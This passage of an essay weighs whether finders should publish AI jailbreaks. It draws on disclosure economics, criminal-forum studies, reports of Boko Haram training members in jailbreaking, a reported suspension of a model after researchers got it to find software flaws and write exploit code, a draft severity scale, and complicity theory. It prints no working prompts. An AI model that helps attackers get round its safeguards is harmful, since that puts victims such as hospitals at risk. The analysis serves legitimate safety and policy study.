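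Ablon and Bogart raise a similar possibility to explain their low collision rates. Two people may rarely find the same flaw because there are so many, in which case disclosing one protects customers only modestly. They add that the flaws may instead be very hard to find, and that even a small chance of an enemy finding the same one might justify disclosure if the consequences were severe enough.

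Rescorla's objection is very strong for a model like Grok 4.5. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 worked. If someone had published one of them and the developer had blocked only that one, 384 would still have worked, and an attacker's chance of success with a randomly chosen combination would have fallen from 77% to 76.8%.

If attackers can easily find jailbreaks by themselves because there are hundreds of them, publishing one does little harm, but blocking it does little good either. Defending free release on the grounds that jailbreaks are easy to find therefore works only if attackers are close to finding the particular one being published, or if fixing it also stops many others.

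The second of these is quite plausible. A published jailbreak can expose a whole class of weakness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a class from a few examples. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness in the test results belonged to a known class of attack that already had defences. Two models resisted all 1,500 combinations, which suggests that broad repairs are possible. Rescorla's worry about unpatched customers also matters less for a chatbot, since its users have no patch to install.

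So finding jailbreaks can make people safer even when there are hundreds of them. But the developer can learn about a class of jailbreaks from a private report with a few examples. The reply to Rescorla is therefore a good reason to look for jailbreaks and report them, but a weaker reason to publish the examples.

### What researchers say when they publish attacks

Academic researchers have had to defend publishing attacks for years, and their reasons are usually more careful than those given on social media. An early and influential example is the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Andy Zou and colleagues, which described an automatic way to generate jailbreaks. They told the affected companies before publishing the full method and code. In their ethics statement, they argued that the method was simple, that similar ones had already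 appeared, and that any determined team would have discovered it. They expected little extra harm at first because jailbreaks were already public, but thought the risks would grow as people used language models more widely.

The last part of that defence depends on what chatbots could do in 2023. A jailbroken chatbot can now do much more for a criminal, so a researcher who copies the statement today would need to make the case again.

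Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed how researchers justify building tools that use language models to break into computer systems, as companies sometimes pay testers to do. They read 16 papers covering 15 prototypes. These are hacking tools rather than jailbreaks, but anyone who releases them faces much the same choice. Thirteen of the prototypes came with some discussion of ethics, and their developers had released the code for ten. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

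The most common justification, given in 60% of the papers, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI. Two papers argued that attackers were already using it. In a fifth of the papers, the researchers said their prototype wasn't good enough for real use, which is an odd justification in a paper about how well the prototype works. Happe and Cito give the example of a team that reassured readers in its ethics section that its system's abilities were limited, although the system had fully completed its attack in five out of ten test networks.

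Researchers who study AI hacking have disagreed about whether to release their code. Fang and colleagues, who built AI agents that hack websites, withheld the details because they thought the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. Zhang and colleagues, who built a set of hacking tests for language models, released everything. They argued that other scientists need the code and data to check a result, and that sharing the code lets others build on it. They also cited an argument that restrictions hurt law-abiding people more than criminals, who can get similar tools on the black market.

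Zhang and colleagues are right that checking matters. If a developer claims to have blocked a jailbreak, someone outside the company has to try it to check the claim. A researcher with a new defence also needs real attacks to test it on, preferably the same ones other researchers used, because nobody can tell whose defence is better if everyone tests against their own private collection.

But only scientists and perhaps a few hundred other people need access to the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and gave the companies the full version before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This arrangement will probably disadvantage students and hobbyists, who often find jailbreaks but can't easily show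 that they are "established". It still meets most of the scientific need without making the attacks public.

Happe and Cito lean towards openness, though they have an interest in the matter, since three of the papers they reviewed were their own and all three came with code. They think researchers can release general-purpose hacking tools, much as the security industry already does, but should report specific flaws to the people responsible before publishing them. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards looks more like a specific flaw, so even they give the hobbyist little support for posting hers tonight. A program that generates new jailbreaks for any model is closer to a general tool, so its release would be easier to justify on their reasoning, although it may well be more dangerous than a single prompt.

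### What the public has a right to know

People who rely on a chatbot have a good claim to know when its safeguards are weak. A school choosing between two chatbots may want the one that is harder to misuse. A legislator deciding whether to regulate developers needs to know whether the developers' promises are true. People who will never use a chatbot may still be harmed by someone who does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They think policymakers, users and the wider public should learn that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to tell them, but that it is unsafe to post a powerful one openly before the developer has fixed it.

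A school choosing a chatbot needs to know which safeguards fail, how often and with what consequences, but it doesn't need a working prompt. FAR.AI's public leaderboard ranks four models and estimates the cost of breaking each one, which is much more useful to a school or a legislator than a prompt they would have to test themselves. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks.

A defender of free release can reply that people believe FAR.AI because it is an established organisation with technical staff. If an unknown hobbyist says that a famous company's safeguards fail, the company can deny it or call the problem minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, and that they dispute severity even when FAR.AI reports the problem. Publishing the prompt would settle the dispute quickly, because anyone could try it.

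This is probably the best reason to publish the prompt itself, but it applies only when she can't prove her claim in a safer way. She could demonstrate the jailbreak to a journalist or a university researcher, using a harmless request that the model normally refuses, and they could confirm that it works. If nobody credible will look at it, her case for publishing more is stronger.

Even a warning that leaves out the jailbreak prompt gives attackers some help. Timm and colleagues note that terrorists refused by one model could look for another that will assist them, and a public ranking shows them where to start. FAR.AI evidently decided that the pressure on developers with weaker safeguards was worth this risk. That seems reasonable, since an attacker could discover the same thing by trying four chatbots, whereas most users and legislators couldn't.

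### Whether the market supplies too little

Economists expect markets to supply too little of a public good, because people can enjoy it without paying. Better chatbot safeguards can make hospitals, schools and banks a little safer, but it is hard to charge all of them for that benefit. Each would rather let others pay, so together they pay too little.

Most buyers of jailbreaks have little reason to pay for public information about how different companies' safeguards compare. Criminals buy jailbreaks to use them, while developers buy them to repair their own products and may also want silence, because a public failure is embarrassing. A hobbyist who publishes without pay appears to provide the information that these buyers don't fund.

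Free disclosure fills a gap only if it supplies something scarce. Working jailbreaks for the weaker models are easy to find, since a random search turns one up for $58 or $278. Careful measurement is scarcer. Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests and had specialists review some of them. They also had people check 600 of the models' answers, and found that their automatic grader missed a third of the genuine jailbreaks in biology. Such measurement would be hard to sell, and it takes far more work than posting prompts and screenshots on social media, which leaves most of the measuring undone.

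The economic argument also assumes that more of a public good makes people better off overall, which is why governments pay for lighthouses and basic research. When something helps some people and endangers others, economists want to encourage the helpful part and discourage the rest. A government or foundation could pay for independent testing and require testers to publish their results, without requiring them to publish the prompts. Kannan and Telang favoured a publicly funded body for similar reasons, based on their model of the market for software flaws.

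No organization tests every model today, so volunteers do some of the work that one would do. A hobbyist can contribute by recording how often her jailbreak works on each company's chatbot, having someone else repeat the test, and publishing the figures for free, though she would get less attention for this than for the prompt.

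## The argument that free release lowers the barrier to misuse

Critics of free release say that it gives a working jailbreak to people who could never have found one. That is plainly true of some readers. But an attacker who copies a jailbreak must still do more to cause harm, so free release leads to more misuse only if the lack of a jailbreak was what held the attacker back.

### Three costs an attacker has to pay

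An attacker first has to find a jailbreak that works on a model capable enough to be useful to them. This can take money, skill or months of trying. Once someone posts such a jailbreak for free, an attacker can find it in a few minutes.

He then has to get it to work on his own request. He may need to change the wording, try again when the model refuses, open a new account when the developer closes the old one, and notice when an answer is wrong. A published description of the technique leaves most of this work to him. A working prompt leaves less, and a tool that adapts the prompt and retries automatically may leave almost none.

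Finally, the person misusing the model has to turn its answer into harm. A hacker needs a victim, a way into the victim's systems, and a way to get paid without getting caught. Someone planning a bombing needs materials and a place to work. A published jailbreak prompt or tool doesn't necessarily make any of this easier.

Suppose a criminal expects to make $5,000 by breaking into a small company's network. He would spend $500 worth of his time getting a jailbreak to work for him and another $2,000 on the break-in. These figures are invented, but the estimates by Timm and colleagues can stand in for the cost of finding a jailbreak. They estimated $58 for Grok 4.5, so he would make a profit of $2,442 if he found one himself and $2,500 if somebody posted one for free, and he would go ahead either way. For Claude Fable 5 they estimated over $14,000, so he would give up unless somebody posted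 one. If the break-in cost him $6,000 instead of $2,000, he would give up in every case.

Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers who could carry out the rest of the crime but couldn't find the jailbreak themselves. There will be more of these attackers when the model is well protected, and when its answer leaves them little else to do.

For some crimes, the model's output is very close to the harm. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, describes sellers who made fake nude pictures of real women to order. One charged a dollar a picture in 2023. The picture is itself the harm, so almost no work remains once it is made. Hughes, Collier and Thomas take the demand for such sellers as a sign that safeguards were keeping untrained people from making the pictures themselves. A free jailbreak for a mainstream image generator would let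 those people make them without a seller.

How much work a published jailbreak saves an attacker also depends on what the model can do. If a chatbot only explains a kind of attack, the attacker still has to carry it out. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A universal jailbreak for a model like that could also save an attacker much of the work of breaking in. The model would do that work, but whoever published the jailbreak would have given the attacker access to its abilities.

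### What criminals say about jailbreaks

Hughes and his co-authors picked out 97,895 AI-related discussions from between November 2022 and December 2025 in a very large collection of forum posts. They sorted these by topic with software and read about 3,200 closely. They later added discussions up to July 2026.

Forum users were eager for jailbreaks and for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. They begged for free access and posted excited screenshots of a model talking about crime, usually in very general terms. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack this way or built anything that worked. Beginners complained that the chatbots' code failed unless an expert corrected it. Ready-made attack scripts, which forum members sell or give away, were easier to use. Experienced programmers found chatbots helpful, mostly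 for ordinary coding that needed no jailbreak.

One much-publicised criminal chatbot soon left the market. People claiming to be its developers protested that anyone could get results as good or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. If they were right, they had only repackaged something already free and saved their customers the trouble of reproducing it.

Jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots became harder to find after late 2024, and those that people found usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some users switched to open-weight models, whose jailbreaks last longer, but those models were slower and much less capable. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major topic on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues call the evidence that safeguards slow beginners down "compelling".

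Defenders of free release can fairly point to the beginners who got a jailbreak and still achieved nothing, but critics can also fairly argue that safeguards that frustrate criminals and slow them down are worth protecting from people who publish ways round them. A single free prompt probably gives a beginner a few days with a tool he can't use very well. A steady supply is more serious, because it saves attackers from looking for a new jailbreak every time the old one stops working.

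Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Hughes and colleagues studied the low-level underground, leaving out organised crime and governments. They accept that people who succeed with AI may not want to advertise it, but argue that a seller with a real success would have every reason to do so. That seems right for people who sell hacking tools, but less so for people who use the tools themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking operations.

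### Jailbreak training inside Boko Haram

Alarming reports of jailbreaking have come from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Her July 2026 report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, takes its title from a former commander's remark. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said that both of the group's main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to improve explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

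Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, including in jailbreaking. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions set up special units to question the chatbots and pass on the answers. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. When a model refused a request, the trained users tried to get around the refusal, asked their trainers for help, or switched to another account.

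An organisation like this needs only one person who can find a jailbreak and a few who can make it work for hundreds of fighters, so free release would save it less work than it would save somebody acting alone. HSToday doesn't report where the trainers got their techniques. If they copied them from public posts, the people who posted them helped to arm Boko Haram, but if they worked out their own, keeping those posts offline would have made no difference.

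The former members' accounts also show how high the third cost can be. One faction wanted to get motorcycles over the trenches around fortified bases, a case that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also describes. The fighters used AI to copy a stunt from a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

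Juelich relied on what former members remembered and were willing to tell her. They said their bombs had become more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. She didn't measure how much of this was due to AI, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that couldn't have happened otherwise. She also didn't test whether the same tricks would work on the latest safeguards. Some of the requests were for general information that a chatbot might have given anyone. Even so, the study is good evidence that a violent group considered jailbreaking worth organised training, and that existing safeguards didn't reliably stop it.

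### Novices in a biology laboratory

Worries about jailbreaks are greatest for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 to see how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

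About 5% of the people with AI and about 7% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, which was four or five people in each group. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. So the models may have helped a little, but most people still couldn't do the work, which takes practical skill that a written answer doesn't provide.

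The trial measured the third obstacle and did not involve jailbreaks. It shows roughly what a novice could have done with a cooperative model in mid-2025. So few people finished that it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models may be better at teaching. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and might lack only a piece of information.

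### Whether anyone has measured the effect of publication

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals said about AI in general, Juelich studied a group that had private trainers, and Hong and colleagues studied help from a model. To show that publication causes misuse, a researcher would have to separate its effect from that of other changes at the same time, such as the release of a more capable model.

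Researchers could test whether free release increases misuse by comparing misuse before and after someone posts a jailbreak, on one model that it works on and one that it doesn't. If harmful use rose on the first model and stayed level on the second, the jailbreak would be the most likely explanation. Developers have the records for this, but they would count only the misuse they recognise, and a good jailbreak might hide some of it. They would also start blocking the prompt as soon as they saw the post, so the study would measure the combined effect of publishing the jailbreak and blocking it.

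Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for abusive AI images as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. If the price dropped each time somebody published a jailbreak, that would suggest the barrier had fallen. An outsider could track these prices without a developer's help.

Without such a study, the critics' case rests on the reasoning that free release makes misuse easier, and on evidence that some criminals and terrorists want jailbreaks. This case is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many crimes, if any, a typical release leads to.

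### The view that attackers have easier routes

Some people think jailbreaks hardly matter because attackers have better ways to get what they want. Beginners on criminal forums can use ready-made scripts. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can download an open-weight one and retrain it. For much else, attackers can use a search engine. Researchers mentioned in The Decoder's article on Boko Haram think chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, and they worry more about specialised AI systems for the life sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

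This view fits the forum evidence well and is probably right about most petty criminals most of the time, but it doesn't hold for every jailbreak. A model at the level of Mythos 5 can find new flaws, while a ready-made script exploits known ones. An open-weight model is a good substitute only if it's about as capable as the safeguarded model. Making knowledge easier to find can also matter a great deal to someone who has been stuck for a month.

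This view weakens the case for publishing jailbreaks to get safeguards improved, as does the claim that jailbreaks are easy to find. If attackers don't need a jailbreak, blocking it does little good, though it might still be worth blocking if the flaw is likely to become dangerous as models improve.

To know whether releasing a particular jailbreak makes misuse easier, someone has to check what attackers could do without it. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026.

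### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and claims that people had jailbroken it followed almost at once. The security expert Schneier (2026) noted drily in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction against cyberattacks had lasted only days. When SecurityWeek asked about one researcher's post, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that it showed a jailbreak. The spokesperson said the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but that separate classifiers still protected against the worst uses. By the spokesperson's account, a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That test is stricter than the one Anthropic uses elsewhere, since its categories include "minor" jailbreaks that are very unlikely to hurt anyone.

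Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the finding that led to the suspension. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

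Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it had cut off everybody by about 10 p.m.

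Anthropic objected the same evening. Its statement said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for findings like this, no leading developer could release anything new.

The company published more detailed tests on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift, and posting it publicly would have saved him only the effort of finding it.

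Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, because its newest product was off the market and its safeguards were in question. Anyone with Amazon's report could easily repeat the tests, which counts in their favour. But results like these depend on how much help the weaker models get, since a flaw is easier to find once somebody knows where it is. Finding the same flaws as the report also doesn't show what else the technique might have found. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but that is the company's own judgement.

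Anthropic's descriptions of the finding also don't quite fit together. In its first statement, it mentioned only the discovery of flaws. In the later post, it acknowledged the exploit code too, but still described everything as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet when Anthropic explained its classifiers in more detail, it put writing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block. A demonstration can be useless to attackers and still be a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic stressed how little this one would help attackers and said less about the possible failure of its safeguards.

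The main outside expert to comment agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She had read the report, which Anthropic had shown her. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. The official's point is a reason to be careful with the model, but it doesn't answer the claim that this jailbreak unlocked nothing special.

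The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already found the model too restrictive before the new classifier added to the false alarms. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The centre has not said so itself, so the claim is not good independent evidence.

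Amazon never released its jailbreak to the public, so the episode isn't evidence of what free release does, but it does show that overreacting to a jailbreak can do a lot of damage. Anthropic says the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access for two and a half weeks over a technique that may have helped no attacker. The government and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

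### The draft severity scale

Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the scoring of software flaws, where companies took two decades to learn they needed a standard way to decide what to fix first.

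A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is the scale's term for uplift. The maximum is 4, for answers at the level of a domain expert or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses them. If the score is 0, the grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
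- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models a working attack takes, assuming that the attacker already has the technique.
- **Discoverability** runs from 0 for a confidential technique to full marks for a public one, or for one that is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

The total gives a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

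The axes correspond fairly well to the three kinds of work an attacker faces. Discoverability covers finding a jailbreak, ease of weaponization covers most of the work of reproducing it, and capability gain concerns how much of the remaining work the model does for the attacker.

### Scoring the hobbyist's jailbreak

The hobbyist's jailbreak gets a chatbot to help with most kinds of computer intrusion, so it scores 3 for breadth. Suppose the chatbot's answers are useful to people with some experience but wouldn't impress an expert, so the jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain. An attacker would need several tries and some skill to get anything usable, so it scores 2 for ease of weaponization. The table shows how the total depends on what she does with the jailbreak. The figures are raw totals, not CJS levels, and are based on the assumption that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability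 gain does.

| Axis | She reports it in confidence | She posts the prompt | She posts a tool that adapts the prompt and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Raw total** | **7** | **11** | **13** |

Posting the prompt adds four points, though nothing about the chatbot has changed. Turning it into a tool adds two more.

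Suppose she has a second jailbreak, which gets the chatbot to explain a simple attack that beginners' tutorials already cover. It scores 0 for capability gain, so the grading stops at CJS-0, whether she publishes the jailbreak or keeps it private. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar example from Anthropic. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gave CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

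Publishing a jailbreak may also make no difference if it is very easy to find. If any competent attacker could come up with her first prompt in an afternoon, it would get full marks for discoverability and a total of 11 even if she told nobody. On this scale, publishing a jailbreak makes it more serious only when it is useful to attackers and hard for them to find, which is also when the criminal with $5,000 to gain would change his mind.

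### Problems with the scale

Adding up the scores can give strange results. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers very little but is public, broad and easy to use. It might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 13. Another gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but takes some skill to use and is known only to a trusted reporter. It might score 4, 4, 2 and 0, for a total of 10. Most people would be more worried about the second one getting out. Graders could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first one's. Multiplying capability gain by the other scores might work better, because how easy a jailbreak is to get matters more when the jailbreak is dangerous.

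The scale could also encourage people to publish. A finder who wants credit would rather have her jailbreak scored critical than medium, and she can raise the score by posting it. Graders could avoid this by scoring how serious each jailbreak was when it was reported and how serious it is now, and basing any credit or reward on the first score.

A more basic problem is that developers grade reports about their own models and have reasons to play them down, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn even though they support the scale. A developer can end the process by deciding that the capability gain is zero, which is essentially what Anthropic said about Amazon's finding. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had just won that argument when it helped write a scale in which the same point is decisive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that finders should ideally be able to appeal to an independent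 expert, and that developers should publish statistics on how often they overrule one.

Capability gain also depends on what attackers can already do with other tools, which keeps changing. Anthropic is right that a jailbreak matters less once every attacker has a tool that does the same thing, but those tools include other companies' models. If one developer releases a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks for everybody else's models would be graded as less serious, even though the world has become more dangerous. A jailbreak that scored zero could also start to matter again if an update makes the model more capable. Somebody would have to keep regrading old jailbreaks, and the draft doesn't specify who.

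The baseline also varies from person to person. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps domain experts "and not only novices". An expert may gain nothing from a jailbreak that saves a novice six months of study. The forum evidence suggests that novices don't get far at present, so it may be sensible to prioritize jailbreaks that help experts. But critics of free release worry most about novices, and a low score wouldn't show that novices had gained nothing.

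Finally, the scale covers only hacking, so nobody can use it to grade jailbreaks for ordinary fraud or the ones that Boko Haram used for explosives. It would need changes before it could cover biological weapons, because a jailbreak that gave complete help with one dangerous virus would score low for breadth but could still kill millions of people. Graders could use their discretion to raise the level, but a scale that needs an exception for the worst case is a poor fit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to work together on standards for those other dangers. Until they do, someone who finds a biology jailbreak has no agreed scale for judging whether it is too dangerous to post.

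## Who answers for what others do with a published jailbreak

Suppose the hobbyist posts her universal jailbreak under her own name, without telling the company, and writes that she wants the safeguards fixed. The company sees the post that afternoon but needs ten days to build a defence. A week later, a stranger copies the prompt, gets the chatbot to help him break into a clinic's network, and locks the patient records until the clinic pays. The clinic has to postpone operations, and one patient suffers lasting harm.

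The stranger is obviously to blame. The hobbyist says she only published information, and the company says the stranger broke its rules. Philosophers have long examined excuses like these, mostly in cases about weapons, poison and war.

### Whether the stranger's choice clears the hobbyist

The hobbyist's simplest defence is that the stranger chose to commit the crime. Philosophers and lawyers call this intervening agency. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken, and as the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them and burns down the forest. Hart and Honoré thought only the second man caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causes.

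There is good reason to accept something like this, because without it a chemistry teacher would answer for every former pupil who made a bomb, and nobody could safely teach, publish or sell anything useful that others could misuse.

But the defence is weaker when the first person could foresee the crime. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The thief's choice was as free as the stranger's, yet the court made the decorator pay, because guarding against thieves was the reason he should have locked the door. The hobbyist can reply that the decorator had agreed to look after the house, whereas she has promised the clinic nothing. That would be a good answer if she had only failed to protect the clinic, but she also gave the means of attack to anyone who wanted it.

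A carmaker knows that some buyers will drive drunk, so foreseeability can't be the whole test either. The likelihood and severity of the misuse also matter, as does how much legitimate use would be lost by preventing it. Most people buy cars for ordinary travel. A working prompt for computer intrusion has far fewer innocent uses, and the hobbyist could have warned people without publishing it. The stranger is the main wrongdoer because he chose to misuse the prompt, but the hobbyist may still have done wrong by releasing it.

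### Causing, enabling and complicity

The hobbyist enabled the stranger's crime, but enabling is sometimes innocent, so the question is when it becomes blameworthy complicity. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives the fullest answer. The book grew partly out of the dilemmas of aid workers whose help also benefits warlords.

Lepora and Goodin's later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that does, or could, help to cause it. People who carry out a wrong together are each full wrongdoers rather than merely complicit, and someone whose involvement has no effect is not complicit. The hobbyist falls between these two cases. She would be a full wrongdoer if she had joined the stranger in planning the attack. A forum member who applauds afterwards, and encourages nobody to do it again, contributes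 nothing.

A contributor is responsible only if she acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that her act might contribute to something wrong. Lepora and Goodin don't require her to share the wrongdoer's purpose, although sharing it makes her more blameworthy. So the hobbyist can't escape responsibility by pointing out that she wanted better safeguards or had never heard of the clinic. Anyone who can build a universal jailbreak for hacking can work out that some of its readers will want to hack.

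How much she contributed is a separate question. Lepora and Goodin measure how central a contribution is by listing the ways the wrong might happen and adding up the probabilities of those that require the contribution. Suppose that, if the stranger attacks the clinic, there is a 60% chance that he needs her prompt, a 25% chance that he uses another jailbreak, and a 15% chance that he uses a ready-made script. Her contribution's centrality is then 60%. It also counts for more if she can't reverse it, which is true of most online posts, and for less if the harm still depends on many chance events and other people's choices. This last factor is their version of intervening agency, in which a later choice reduces her responsibility by making the harm less certain but doesn't cancel it.

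*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

If the hobbyist's responsibility is 1, the badness of the attack 0.8, her contribution 0.6 and her shared purpose 0, her blame is 0.48. If similar prompts were already widely available and her contribution was only 0.05, her blame would be 0.04. If her contribution was 0.6 but she had half hoped that someone would attack a hospital, giving a shared purpose of 0.3, her blame would be 0.78. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such things to two decimal places. The formula is still useful because it multiplies the other factors by responsibility, so if she had none, for example because someone forced her to post, her blame would be zero however bad the attack was.

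Lepora and Goodin tie a helper's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how much the wrongdoer is to blame. If the stranger turned out to be a confused fifteen-year-old, people would blame him less, but the hobbyist would be no less to blame. They also judge a contribution by what the helper could have expected when she made it. If the stranger had caught flu that week and the clinic had come to no harm, the hobbyist would have acted just as badly. By the same reasoning, bad luck does not make a finder guilty if she took every sensible precaution.

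In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) compares two people who attempt the same murder, one of whom fails by chance. He thought that they couldn't differ in what they deserve, even though most of us feel differently about each of them. His view counts against a finder who says her record is clean because nobody has traced a crime to her prompts.

### Whether the harm was only a side effect

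The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, allows some harms that a person foresees but doesn't intend. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some people living nearby will die. The doctrine may permit this, but it forbids bombing the same people to terrify their government into surrender.

The hobbyist seems to have a similar excuse. She wanted a repair and foresaw some misuse. According to Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, several writers simply assume that dilemmas about research with both good and harmful uses are cases of double effect. Uniacke asks whether the doctrine is relevant to them at all. *The principle of double effect in ethics* lists five conditions, and the hobbyist has to meet all of them:

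- the act is good, or at least neutral, in itself;
- she intends only the good effect;
- the good effect doesn't result from the bad one;
- she has a serious enough reason to accept the harm;
- there is no less troubling way to achieve the same good.

Whether the act is neutral depends on how we describe it. We could accurately call it "publishing a true statement about a chatbot", which sounds harmless, or "giving strangers a tool for breaking into networks", which does not. It would be unfair to reject her case on the description alone, so we can assume that the act is neutral, and that she is sincere and intends only to get the flaw fixed.

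It is harder to say whether the good effect results from the bad one, because her post could push the company to act in different ways. It might embarrass the company by proving in public that its safeguards fail. In that case the danger to the clinic is a side effect, since she needs only the proof. Or it might frighten the company into rushing to finish a repair before somebody uses the prompt. Her plan then works only because the clinic and everyone else are in danger for a while, since anybody can use the prompt.

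She can reply that she needed the danger but not the harm. Her plan would have succeeded completely if the company had blocked the prompt within a day and nobody had been hurt, whereas the terror bomber's plan fails if the deaths frighten nobody. This is a fair reply to the doctrine as it is usually stated, but a kidnapper who hopes for a quick ransom doesn't need to hurt his hostage either. Warren Quinn, who revised the doctrine in 1989, thought it was especially hard to justify using people for one's own ends in a way that harms them, even if the harm is no part of the plan. The hobbyist has far better intentions than a kidnapper but less control, because she can't stop the people who copied her prompt.

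Her reason might be serious enough to justify some risk if publishing gets the company to fix a universal jailbreak that criminals already use. It would not justify much risk if the company would have made the repair three days later anyway.

She will usually fail the last condition. If embarrassing the company was enough, she could have demonstrated the jailbreak without publishing the prompt. If she was relying on fear, she could have reported the jailbreak privately before trying to frighten anyone. She might pass if publishing the prompt was the only way to prove her claim, but in the case described, she hadn't even told the company.

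### "Someone else would have published it"

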